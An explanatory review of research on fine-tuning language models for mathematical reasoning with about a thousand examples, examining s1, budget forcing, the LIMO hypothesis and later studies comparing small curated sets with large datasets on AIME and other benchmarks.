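# Teaching Language Models to Reason with About a Thousand Examples: s1, LIMO and the Tests of Their Claim

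## From LIMA to s1: a thousand reasoning examples and forced thinking time

In early 2025, two research groups reported that about a thousand worked solutions were enough to make a general-purpose language model good at competition mathematics. Their models were s1 and LIMO. Both groups argued that the model could already reason and that the examples only brought the ability out.

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Developers then train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train it to predict the answers in these examples, token by token. The starting model is the model before SFT. If a stronger model wrote the answers, the procedure is called distillation. The stronger model is then the teacher, and the model being trained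 is the student.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and responses to see how few examples would be enough. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Human judges compared answers to 300 new prompts and rated LIMA's as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The researchers took this as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis: "A model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and alignment, their word for the later tuning, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". In a side experiment on a smaller model, increasing the number of examples up to sixteenfold did not improve the answers.

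That evidence concerned helpfulness and style, and hard mathematics looks more like a skill than a format. A reasoning model writes a long trace, with checks and changes of course, before it answers. In January 2025, developers were teaching models to do this by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good answers) or by training them on far more than a thousand traces. The open model Sky-T1 was trained on 17,000, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 for the models it distilled from its reasoning model r1.

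A common test was AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The contest is for high-school students who qualify through earlier rounds. UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026* describes its format as two papers of 15 problems each, with every answer a whole number from 0 to 999. Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points.

### How the authors built s1K

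In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to produce a reasoning model. They started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly in mathematics with some in other sciences. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and an answer for each question, then discarded nearly all of the resulting examples.

Removing the questions where the call to Gemini had failed left 54,116. Removing badly formatted ones, such as those that referred to missing images, then left 51,581. The next filter was difficulty. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct tried every question, and a third model marked their attempts against reference answers. Dropping every question that either Qwen model solved removed more than half of the pool and left 24,496.

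The last step selected for variety. After a model sorted the questions by subject, s1 repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, with odds that favoured long traces, until the set, called s1K, held 1,000 questions. That total includes 384 questions admitted earlier from trusted sources without the later filters. Favouring long traces also selected for difficulty a second time, on the assumption that Gemini wrote more when a problem was harder.

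Two features of s1K matter for the argument about what it taught. The larger of the two Qwen models was also the starting model, so most of s1K consists of questions that the starting model had just got wrong. The dataset was also not filtered for correct traces. The grader passed only 53.6% of the final thousand, so nearly half of the traces the student learned to imitate ended in an answer the grader judged wrong.

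s1-32B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. Training went through the thousand examples five times (five epochs) in batches of 16, for a total of 315 weight updates. It took about 7 hours of GPU time, compared with 394 for training on the full pool of 59,000 examples.

For a later version, s1.1, they kept the thousand questions and the training method but had a different teacher, DeepSeek's r1, write new traces. The new model matched s1-32B's best AIME24 score of 56.7 and beat it on the paper's two other tests, scoring 95.4 against 93.0 on MATH500 (500 competition problems) and 63.6 against 59.6 on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). Since the questions were the same, the improvement must come from the traces or from chance in a single training run.

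### What thirty problems can establish

The starting model scored 26.7 on AIME24, which is 8 problems out of 30. Fine-tuning raised the score to 50.0, or 15 problems, and budget forcing, a way of controlling how long the model reasons, raised it to 56.7, or 17. With fine-tuning alone, MATH500 rose from 84.0 to 92.6 and GPQA Diamond from 49.0 to 56.6. Gemini, the teacher model, had solved 18 of the AIME24 problems, one more than its student with budget forcing. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored well above both at 72.6. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether a thousand examples could be enough to match that score.

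These scores are from early 2025, and leading models have since moved from school contests to research. In October 2026, Aaronson discussed 372 papers of AI-produced mathematics that OpenAI had just released (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

To test whether the selection helped, the s1 paper trained the same starting model on four other sets drawn from the same pool. The 95% confidence intervals below are for the difference from s1K on AIME24, in percentage points.

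| Training set | AIME24 | Difference from s1K | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | −26.7 to −3.3 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | −40.0 to −10.0 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | −36.7 to 0.0 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | −13.3 to +20.0 | 92.8 | 58.1 |
| s1K | 50.0 | | 93.0 | 57.6 |

s1 concludes that quality, difficulty and diversity are all needed together. On AIME24, the random and diverse sets scored clearly below s1K, and the longest-trace set very probably did too. The other benchmarks support this conclusion less well. On GPQA Diamond, none of the differences is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the longest-trace set scored two points above s1K. The confidence intervals come from resampling the test problems, so they don't cover the variation from choosing another random thousand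 examples or from training again on the same thousand. Either could plausibly change a result by a few problems.

The fourth row, for the full pool, matters most for the wider claim. The full pool did no worse than s1K and solved one more problem on AIME24, so the experiment does not support the idea that a small set teaches better than a large one. It does support the claim that about a sixtieth of the data, chosen with care, did roughly as well with about a fifty-sixth of the computing time. That comparison is imprecise, since the results are consistent with the full pool being anywhere from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

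The interval is so wide because AIME24 has only 30 problems. If a model has an even chance on every problem, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points, so a 95% interval extends about 18 points either way. A test this small can still detect large effects, such as the jump from 8 problems to 15. On MATH500, the fine-tuned model solved 43 more problems than the starting model, which removes any serious doubt that the fine-tuning helped. But AIME24 can't reliably detect a difference between two trained models whose scores are only one or two problems apart.

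Randomness in the model's own sampling adds more noise. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across their tests, with some of the largest on AIME24. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging reduces the noise on each problem, but AIME24 still has only 30 problems, as *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out. Models may also have seen some of those problems before, since *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a related training method, reports that AIME 2024 problem statements are partly present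 in pretraining data.

These scores are uncertain, including the starting model's. Guojun Wu, an independent researcher who studied s1, ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same 30 problems with a different prompt and averaged 13.3 over three runs, half the 26.7 in the s1 paper. If the lower figure is more accurate, fine-tuning improved the model more than the s1 paper reported. Other groups have re-scored s1 and s1.1 over many runs, and their results are covered in the comparison of small and large training sets.

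### Budget forcing

The second half of the s1 recipe changes nothing in the model. Budget forcing acts while the model is generating, and it relies on the special marker with which the model ends its reasoning and turns to its answer. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose a maximum number of reasoning tokens and, if wanted, a number of times to refuse the model's attempt to stop.
2. Let the model reason.
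3. If it reaches the maximum, insert the end-of-reasoning marker. The model now has to answer with whatever it has.
4. If it produces the marker by itself and refusals remain, suppress the marker, append the word "Wait", and return to step 2.
5. Otherwise, let it answer.

The s1 paper illustrates step 4 with the question of how many r's are in "raspberry". The model counted two and tried to stop. After "Wait" was added to its text, it went back to the question, attributed its first answer to a hasty reading, and answered three.

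Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, class this as single-trajectory scaling, in which all the extra computation goes into one line of reasoning. A model that misunderstood the problem early on has no other attempt to fall back on, so it can recover only by revising its own text. The word "Wait" encourages it to do so. The alternative is to sample many separate solutions and take the most common answer. Muennighoff and colleagues tried this with the starting model, using up to 64 solutions per problem, but the results did not match those of s1-32B.

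s1 also tests gentler ways of controlling length. Giving the model a token limit in the prompt failed because it cannot count tokens reliably. Limiting the number of steps failed too, because the model wrote longer steps when allowed fewer, and the total length barely changed. Surprisingly, when the model was resampled until a solution fit under a length limit, accuracy fell as the limit rose. s1 speculates that a trace usually stays short when the model finds a sound approach immediately, and grows long when it makes mistakes and has to backtrack. Length alone is therefore no sign of better reasoning, and any benefit from "Wait" has to come from what the model does with the extra tokens.

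The rise from 50.0 to 56.7 on AIME24 is two problems. If "Wait" corrected two answers and spoiled none, the probability of both changes going the right way by luck is one in four. The 56.7 is also the best result from several settings tried on the test problems themselves; with two refusals the score was 53.3. The evidence for choosing "Wait" over other words is even weaker. Two refusals with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word left the score at 50.0, one problem below "Wait". GPQA Diamond provides a little more evidence of a benefit, with a rise from 56.6 to 59.6, or six questions out of 198, though "Hmm" and "Alternatively" also reached 59.6. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) nonetheless concludes from the same 50-to-57 rise that even a crude intervention of this sort improves performance. That general claim may well be true, but a two-problem gain is weak evidence for it.

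The paper's more ambitious claim was to be the first to reproduce the curves OpenAI had shown for its o1 model in 2024. o1's accuracy had climbed steadily as the model spent more computation on each question, but OpenAI had not published the method. Muennighoff and colleagues plotted s1-32B's accuracy against its average reasoning length and got a rising line as well.

In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (July 2025), Wu showed that most of s1's curve of accuracy against thinking time covers lengths shorter than the model would have used unprompted. In that range the experimenter is cutting the reasoning short, and accuracy rises because each looser limit interrupts fewer solutions. Wu imposed maximum lengths on s1 and on three models without the s1 fine-tuning, and all four curves rose. One of the four was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1's starting model, which scored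 poorly at every length but still improved as the limit loosened. A rising curve of this kind is therefore not evidence that the thousand examples taught the model to use more time.

Wu found that making the model think past its stopping point helped very little. Up to four uses of "Wait", s1's accuracy stayed roughly level while its answers to two problems kept changing. It solved one after the first "Wait" and the other after the second. The fourth "Wait" raised the score and the fifth lowered it again. In four other models, two rounds of "Wait" raised average accuracy by 0 to 3.3 points, and at each round the models kept their previous answer in 70% to 99% of cases. They often wrote that they would re-check, then repeated the same solution. Raising the temperature reduced repetition but made most of the models much less accurate.

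Wu's test also has weaknesses. It uses the same 30 problems, with at most three runs per model. Inserting a marker did not stop the other models from reasoning, so Wu had to cut them off by changing their instructions, which differs slightly from the s1 procedure. The point about truncation still holds, since it hardly depends on the exact scores. Wu contrasts s1 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, whose traces grew longer during training while its accuracy rose. More computation took that model past its earlier best, whereas a cap on length can only hold a model at or below the best it already had.

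Muennighoff and colleagues had conceded a good part of this in their own discussion. They wrote that the gains flatten out at about six refusals, that refusing too often can send the model into repetitive loops, and that the context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) sets a hard limit. They also noted that their curve covers a wide range of accuracies partly because scaling *down* behaves predictably. Wu mostly disagrees with them about how much of the curve scaling down accounts for. On the published numbers, it accounts for nearly all of the curve, apart from the two problems.

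### "Activates"

Muennighoff and colleagues, who presented the paper at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, offer a hypothesis for why the model went from solving 8 problems to solving 15 after 315 updates. They suggest that it could already reason before finetuning, because its trillions of tokens of pretraining data included large amounts of reasoning. They write, "Our sample-efficient finetuning stage just activates it", and compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

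The comparison with LIMA stretches the original claim. Zhou and colleagues argued that a thousand examples can teach a model which format to answer in. In s1, the examples teach it to produce thousands of tokens of working, and it then solves problems that it had failed before. This counts as teaching a format only if the starting model already had the mathematical knowledge and lacked just the habit of writing out its work at length, checking it and starting again when it went wrong. The flawed traces fit this reading rather well, because wrong answers in nearly half of the examples would matter less if the model was learning a way of working. But apart from ordinary test scores and majority votes, the paper has no experiment that measures what the starting model could already do. The traces also came from a stronger model, so the starting model may have learned something new from them.

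## LIMO: 817 examples and the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis

A few days after s1 appeared, a second group, GAIR-NLP, reported a similar result from slightly fewer examples. *LIMO* (2025) fine-tuned the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 817 worked solutions and reported scores of 57.1 on AIME24 and 94.8 on MATH500. Its last author, Pengfei Liu, had also worked on LIMA, and its title, *Less Is More for Reasoning*, follows LIMA's *Less Is More for Alignment*.

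Muennighoff and colleagues had hypothesized in passing that the examples activate an existing ability. LIMO made a similar explanation its main claim, called it the Less-Is-More Reasoning Hypothesis, and presented a series of experiments to support it.

### What the hypothesis claims

The hypothesis is about models whose pretraining has already given them comprehensive knowledge of a subject. In such models, "sophisticated reasoning can emerge through minimal but strategically designed demonstrations of cognitive processes". How much it takes to bring the reasoning out then depends on two conditions, and the difficulty of the task is not one of them:

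1. The knowledge that the model gained in pretraining is complete enough for the subject.
2. The examples work as "cognitive templates", which show the model how to use that knowledge.

Suppose a model has learned the standard theorems about circles and tangents but stops after one short attempt at a geometry problem. A worked solution in number theory would teach it no geometry, but might teach it to try an approach, check an intermediate result and go back if the result looks wrong. According to the hypothesis, the model lacks only that habit, and a few hundred demonstrations can supply it.

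LIMO's hypothesis goes further than LIMA's in two ways. It concerns problems that the starting model mostly fails, whereas LIMA's concerned the format of answers. It also depends on the model having room to write at length before it answers, since a template for checking and backtracking is useless to a model that must answer at once.

A weakness of the hypothesis is that neither condition has an independent measure. If 800 examples fail to improve a model, a defender can say that the model's knowledge was incomplete or that the templates were poor. Testing the hypothesis requires changing one condition while holding the other fixed, which several of the team's experiments try to do.

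LIMO treats reinforcement learning as just an expensive way to search for good reasoning traces, and concludes that anyone who can get such traces directly can skip the search. But LIMO's own traces came from reasoning models such as r1, which DeepSeek had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, so LIMO relied on a search that DeepSeek had already paid for. This is good evidence that the results of the search can be transferred to another model at low cost, but much weaker evidence that the search was unnecessary.

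The same group later applied the less-is-more idea to reinforcement learning. GAIR-NLP's *LIMR* reports that training on a selected subset of competition problems, less than a sixth of the full set, gave about the same AIME24 accuracy as training on all of them, with no distillation beforehand. This reduces the number of problems reinforcement learning needs, but the model still has to search for solutions.

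### From 817 examples to 800

LIMO exists in two versions, and people often quote their results interchangeably. The February 2025 version has 817 examples and the scores given above. On July 30, 2025, after the COLM conference had accepted the paper, the team released a revision with a new set of 800 examples and a new model, which scored 63.3 on AIME24 and 95.6 on MATH500. The AIME24 scores average 16 attempts per problem, but the 6.2-point improvement is equivalent to solving fewer than two more problems, which is too little to show that the second set is better.

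The first model also scored 44.6 on AIME 2025. The contest was held in February 2025, months after the starting model was released, so memorisation can't easily explain the score.

The revised paper describes the selection in much more detail. The researchers began with tens of millions of problems and removed the easy ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B then attempted each remaining problem 32 times, and the researchers kept only those it solved one to three times (about 3% to 9%). This filter, which left 2,125 problems, was stricter than s1's because DeepSeek's model was much stronger than the two that s1 used. Reasoning models then generated several solutions to each problem. The researchers scored the solutions with a formula, chose the best one for each problem, and kept the 800 problems whose solutions scored highest.

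The formula bases 30% of the score on length, 20% on checking words such as "verify", 25% on tentative words such as "perhaps", and 25% on connectives such as "therefore". The word counts are relative to the solution's length.

For example, suppose that each part of the score runs from 0 to 1 and that two solutions reach the right answer to the same problem. The first, a long solution with many second thoughts, gets 0.9 for length, 0.8 for checking, 0.8 for tentative words and 0.4 for connectives. Its score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.73. The second, a compact textbook proof, gets 0.2 for length, 0.1 for checking, 0 for tentative words and 0.9 for connectives. Its score is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0 + 0.225, or about 0.31.

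Many mathematicians would prefer the second solution, but the formula scores the first much higher because it measures style. A check that catches a real error adds no more to the score than a promise to check that is never carried out. Style may be exactly the right thing to select for if the examples teach a way of working, as the hypothesis holds. But when the LIMO paper concludes that the quality of the traces matters, "quality" mostly means that they are long and exploratory.

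### What the team varied

The team tested the second condition, the templates, by training on solutions of different quality. They took 500 questions that each had several correct solutions by different models, sorted the solutions into five levels with their formula, and trained a model on each level. Accuracy on both AIME24 and MATH500 rose with each higher level. Because the questions were the same and all the solutions were correct, the way the solutions were written must account for the difference. The feature responsible is harder to identify. Length has the largest weight in the formula, and longer solutions also give the student more text to learn from. The top level may also contain more solutions from the strongest teacher.

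LIMO next varied the questions, using three sets of 500: one from the two easiest levels of MATH (a graded collection of competition problems), one from its three harder levels, and one from AIME. r1 generated all the solutions. Training on the AIME problems gave 51.5 on AIME24, which the paper describes as a 16% improvement from the choice of problems alone. If that means 16 points over the easiest set, training on the easiest set gave about 35, compared with 16.5 for the starting model. More than half of the gain would then have come from training on r1's solutions to easy problems.

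Difficulty probably helps, but this experiment can't isolate its effect, because r1 tends to write longer solutions to harder problems and AIME problems closely resemble the test. Resemblance can't fully explain the result, though, since the model trained on AIME problems also scored 91.2 on MATH500.

LIMO tested the first condition, knowledge, by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on its examples. This model has the same architecture and size as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its pretraining data was poorer, particularly in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, the older model scored 9.2 on AIME24 and 65.2 on MATH500, while the newer one scored 63.3 and 95.6. The older model therefore gained at most 9.2 points on AIME24, compared with nearly 47 for the newer one. A few hundred good examples are clearly not enough for every model. It is less clear whether the older model did worse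 because it lacked mathematical knowledge. The comparison can be read in other ways, and whether the reasoning was already in the model before fine-tuning depends partly on which reading is right.

Model size matters just as much. The team fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models on the 800 examples, and AIME24 accuracy rose from 2.5% at 3 billion parameters to 68.3% at 72 billion. On MATH500 the largest model scored 94.8%, slightly below the 32-billion-parameter model's 95.6%. All five models belong to the same generation, so differences in pretraining data quality are unlikely to explain the range on AIME24. The result fits the hypothesis if small models retain less of their pretraining data. But they may also be worse at sustaining a long chain of reasoning, which is a separate limitation.

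*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar result from training stronger and weaker models on identical long traces. The stronger models improved across several subjects, while the weaker ones gained little or got worse, even in mathematics, and tended to write longer responses. Ren and colleagues suggest that the weaker models copied the surface of the reasoning without the habits that make it useful. If so, a good template helps only a model capable enough to use it, and knowledge may be only part of that capability.

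### "Less is more" or "little is enough"?

The last of these experiments varied the number of examples. The team ranked all 2,125 problems by the score of their best solution and trained on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000, with the same training recipe each time.

| Examples | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| 1,200 | 64.2 | 95.4 |
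| 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

Training on the best 400 examples raised the AIME24 score by 41 points, compared with 53 points for 2,000 examples. This strongly supports the claim that a few hundred examples are enough to get most of the improvement.

GAIR-NLP also sees diminishing returns beyond 800 examples, with an early plateau. This fits the MATH500 results, though a model that already solves 95% of a test has little room to improve. On AIME24, however, going from 800 examples to 2,000 added 6.3 points, slightly more than the 5.8 points gained between 400 and 800. Each doubling of the data added roughly 5 points throughout. The gain was uneven, with 0.9 points between 800 and 1,200 examples and 5.4 between 1,200 and 2,000, but on a test of 30 problems that could easily be chance.

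The largest set had the best scores on both tests, even though each larger set added solutions that the team's own formula had ranked lower. Taken literally, "less is more" predicts that a larger and less select set will do worse. Some of the gain from 400 to 2,000 examples may have come from longer training, because the same recipe applied to a larger set also means more updates. The experiment also used only problems that had passed a very strict filter, so it doesn't show what would happen if the extra examples were ordinary ones. For that, the LIMO paper relies on comparisons with two much larger public datasets.

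### The comparison with 100,000 examples

The first of these datasets was NuminaMath, a large public collection of mathematics problems and solutions. The team fine-tuned the same starting model on 100,000 of its examples, and the resulting model scored 6.5 on AIME24 and 59.2 on MATH500. The paper's most dramatic claim, a 778% gain on AIME24 with 1% of the data, compares LIMO's score of 57.1 with this 6.5.

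The starting model scored 16.5 without fine-tuning, and training on NuminaMath lowered its score. The 778% gain is relative to that lower score. The gain over the starting model is about 246%, which is still very large.

The two datasets also differ in both size and kind. NuminaMath has 100,000 short solutions and LIMO has 817 long traces, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Ren and colleagues held the size at about 20,000 examples and varied the kind, using Qwen3-14B-Base, a newer and smaller model without instruction tuning. One set contained long traces with correct answers. A second kept only the final step-by-step summaries from those traces. A third used NuminaMath solutions, and a fourth used long traces from Countdown, a simple arithmetic game.

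| Training set | AIME24 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 14.7 | 77.8 |
| Long mathematical traces | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| The same, thinking removed | 17.0 | 82.4 |
| NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 74.8 |
| Long traces from Countdown | 41.7 | 91.5 |

With the number of examples fixed, changing the kind of solution changes the AIME24 score by about 50 points, almost exactly the gap between LIMO and its NuminaMath baseline. The models differ, so the match may be a coincidence, and long traces also contain far more tokens than short solutions. Still, style and length alone can produce a difference as large as LIMO's headline gap, without any advantage from a small training set.

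The Countdown result fits the other half of the hypothesis, that examples teach a way of working. Long traces from an arithmetic game contain hardly any of the mathematics in an AIME problem, yet they raised the score by 27 points. Ren and colleagues attribute this to procedures such as backtracking and verification, which are close to what the LIMO team means by a cognitive template. The result doesn't show that a small number of examples works better than a large one.

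OpenThoughts-114k is a much fairer comparison. Its 114,000 reasoning traces were written by r1 and are similar in style to LIMO's, so the main differences are size and selection. The LIMO paper reports that the starting model scored only 50.2 on AIME24 after training on this set, and averaged 58.3 across ten tests, compared with an average of 78.1 for LIMO. The paper's explanation is that the problems in OpenThoughts were probably too unfocused.

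Open Thoughts, which built the dataset, trained the same starting model on the same 114,000 examples for three epochs. The resulting model, *OpenThinker-32B* (2025), scored 66.0 on AIME24, almost 16 points above LIMO's version of the experiment and also above the revised LIMO model's 63.3. According to Bespoke Labs' *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B*, the AIME scores average five runs, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer and no budget forcing. Open Thoughts scored the first LIMO model the same way.

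| Test | LIMO, 817 examples | OpenThinker-32B, 114,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 56.7 | 66.0 |
| AIME 2025, first paper | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| MATH500 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.1 | 61.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60.0 | 68.9 |

Lenient marking probably doesn't explain the higher AIME24 score, since Open Thoughts measured LIMO at 56.7, close to the 57.1 that LIMO's own team reported. The most likely cause is a difference in training, because a recipe that suits 800 examples may not suit 114,000. Whatever the cause, an unfocused choice of problems can't explain why the LIMO team's baseline scored only 50.2, since training on the same problems produced 66.0 elsewhere. On MATH500, the two groups' scores for the first LIMO model differ by 8 points, so the revised model's 95.6 is not comparable with OpenThinker's 90.6.

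OpenThinker leads on all five tests. Its lead on AIME24 is only about three problems, which would be weak evidence by itself, but Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) re-scored both models on that test in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* and found the same order, with 53.8 for LIMO and 64.2 for OpenThinker. LIMO's claim to have beaten the larger set therefore depends on a baseline that scored well below what the data could produce. Still, LIMO came within about ten points of OpenThinker on AIME24 with roughly 1/140 of the examples.

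## Does a small curated set match a large one?

LIMO and OpenThinker-32B differ in their questions and selection as well as their size, so the number of examples may not explain the ten-point gap between them. In April 2025, Sun and colleagues tried to separate these factors. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on sets of r1's traces that differed in size, subject, length or resemblance to the test, always for five epochs with a batch size of 32. The traces came from a public collection of r1's solutions to mathematics problems, excluding those with wrong answers. Each model attempted every AIME24 problem eight times. The main score is average accuracy, the share of all attempts that were right. The other is coverage, the share of problems solved at least once.

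### The published models, scored again

They first re-scored models that other groups had released, then used the results to rate four of the 30 problems as easy, ten as medium, twelve as hard and four as extremely hard.

| Model | Examples | AIME24 | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 14.6 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 35.8 | 58.8 | 8.3 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 56.3 | 91.3 | 31.3 |
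| LIMO | 817 | 53.8 | 87.5 | 28.1 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 114,000 | 64.2 | 95.0 | 47.9 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | about 1 million | 71.7 | 97.5 | 64.6 |
| r1 | | 78.8 | 98.8 | 78.1 |

s1's 35.8 is far below the 50.0 that Muennighoff and colleagues reported without budget forcing. Sun and colleagues note that published scores sometimes come from a single run, which can inflate them. But the starting model also scored much lower here than in the s1 paper, and close to the 13.3 that Wu measured. The improvement from fine-tuning is therefore about 21 points, nearly the same as the 23 in the s1 paper.

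s1 and s1.1 share their questions and starting model, so the 20 points between them must come almost entirely from the change of teacher from Gemini to r1. The s1 paper's best scores for the two models on this test had been identical. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, list scores of 26.7 with Gemini's traces and 60.0 with r1's on AIME 2025. They also had a third teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer the s1K questions, and the resulting model scored only 40.0 on AIME24. A better model isn't necessarily a better teacher, either. In their larger experiments, traces from QwQ-32B worked better than traces from r1, although r1 scored higher on several of their tests.

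Some of the smaller differences in the table could easily be noise. Averaging eight independent runs reduces the run-to-run variation found by Hochlehnert and colleagues by a factor of √8, to about 2 to 5 points, and the difference between two such averages varies by about 2.5 to 7.5 points. The 20-point gap between s1 and s1.1 is well outside this range, but the 2.5-point gap between s1.1 and LIMO is not. Hochlehnert and colleagues' figures come from smaller models, whose scores may vary more than those of the models in the table. When Sun and colleagues trained several of their own models four times each, the standard deviation of the eight-attempt averages was between 0.8 and 3.7 points.

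### What more examples add

For the size experiment, Sun and colleagues drew traces from a mix of mathematical subjects. They trained for five epochs in batches of 32, and the number of updates below is calculated from those settings.

| Examples | Updates, approx. | Medium problems | Hard problems | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 80 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 55.7 |
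| 2,000 | 310 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 59.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 3,100 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 63.8 |

With 100 examples, the model did worse than with none. With 1,000, it solved nearly all the medium problems, and most of its later gains came from the hard ones. Increasing the set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples added 11 points overall. The slight fall at 20,000 is within the noise. When Sun and colleagues include OpenThinker2-32B, they find that accuracy on the hard problems rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples and levels off at about 65%. These models almost never solved the four extremely hard problems, but even r1, which had written the traces, solved them in only 9% of attempts. Accuracy on the hard problems also grew logarithmically in a similar experiment on AIME 2025.

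Hard problems usually need several steps in a row, and a mistake in any of them spoils the answer. In one, a triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10 is inscribed in a circle. The tangents at two of its corners meet at a point, and a line from the third corner to that point crosses the circle again. The task is to find the length of the chord that this line makes. Sun and colleagues split the solution into four subquestions and had LIMO attempt each one eight times:

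1. Put two corners on a coordinate grid and find the third. LIMO was right every time.
2. Find the circle's centre and radius. It was right in 87.5% of attempts.
3. Find where the tangents meet. It was again right in 87.5%.
4. Find the length of the chord. It was right in 25%.

If each step succeeds or fails independently, LIMO's chance of completing all four is 1.0 × 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.25, or about 19%. LIMO solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts, or 12.5%, which is consistent with 19% given so few attempts. The same calculation gives 33% for s1.1, which solved the problem in 37.5% of its attempts.

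The multiplication is only a rough model. On another hard problem, about a tetrahedron, LIMO failed the subquestion about volume all eight times yet solved the whole problem once. But the multiplication does explain how small improvements can add up. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time finishes 35% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 74%.

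Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, fits this explanation. With eight attempts per problem, LIMO solved about 26 of the 30 and r1 solved 27, even though r1's average accuracy was 25 points higher. s1.1 solved about 23. Sun and colleagues also report coverage of 80% to 90% for their own 1,000-example models, compared with r1's 90%, but their figures pool 32 attempts, eight from each of four training runs, whereas r1 had eight. Extra attempts can only raise coverage, so the comparison favors their models. Training on more than 2,000 examples did not increase coverage, which stayed between 77% and 83% over eight attempts. The larger sets seem mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

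### Does it matter which thousand?

s1 and LIMO both put a great deal of work into selection. To test how much this matters, Sun and colleagues trained on 1,000 traces from a single branch of mathematics at a time. Scores ranged from 51.0 for calculus, which AIME problems don't require, to 58.6 for geometry. The mixed set's 55.7 is in the middle of that range, and so are the re-scored s1.1 and LIMO. On this evidence, neither group's selection did measurably better than taking r1's traces on almost any mathematical subject.

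The comparison is a little unfair to s1 and LIMO, because the traces Sun and colleagues call random were long ones in these experiments, and s1 and LIMO had also selected for length. Traces of ordinary length were enough to reach about 90% on the medium problems, but the shortest traces and Gemini's traces were not.

Sun and colleagues also tried choosing questions by their similarity to the test. A thousand questions similar to AIME24's medium and hard problems gave a score of 56.0, close to the mixed set's 55.7, while the thousand least similar gave 49.6. They emphasise the first comparison, but the second suggests that a poor choice can lower the score by several points. In a separate test, questions matched to the hard problems alone gave 33.6% accuracy on those problems, compared with 28.4% for the mixed set. Doubling the mixed set to 2,000 questions raised its accuracy to 38.5%, without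 using the test questions to choose examples.

These results are hard to reconcile with the s1 paper, where a model trained on a thousand random examples scored 13 points below one trained on s1K. That experiment compared single training runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. It also used Gemini's traces and drew from a different pool, which contained many questions that the starting model could already solve. Selection matters more when the pool is uneven.

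Guha and colleagues, who continued the OpenThoughts project, found partial support for curation in more than a thousand experiments, most of which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 examples. Keeping the questions that a language model rated hardest, or answered at greatest length, beat random choice by 4 to 6 points on average, which supports the emphasis on difficulty in s1 and LIMO. Filtering the answers gave no significant improvement. Variety didn't help much either, since drawing programming questions from the best 16 sources instead of the best two lowered the average score by about five points.

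### Larger sets, other models and agents

Guha and colleagues then applied their best recipe to sets of 316 to 1.2 million examples. Scores on most tests kept rising as the sets grew, although two of the easier mathematics tests were close to saturation at the largest sizes. With 1.2 million examples, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 8.0 to 53.3 on AIME 2025.

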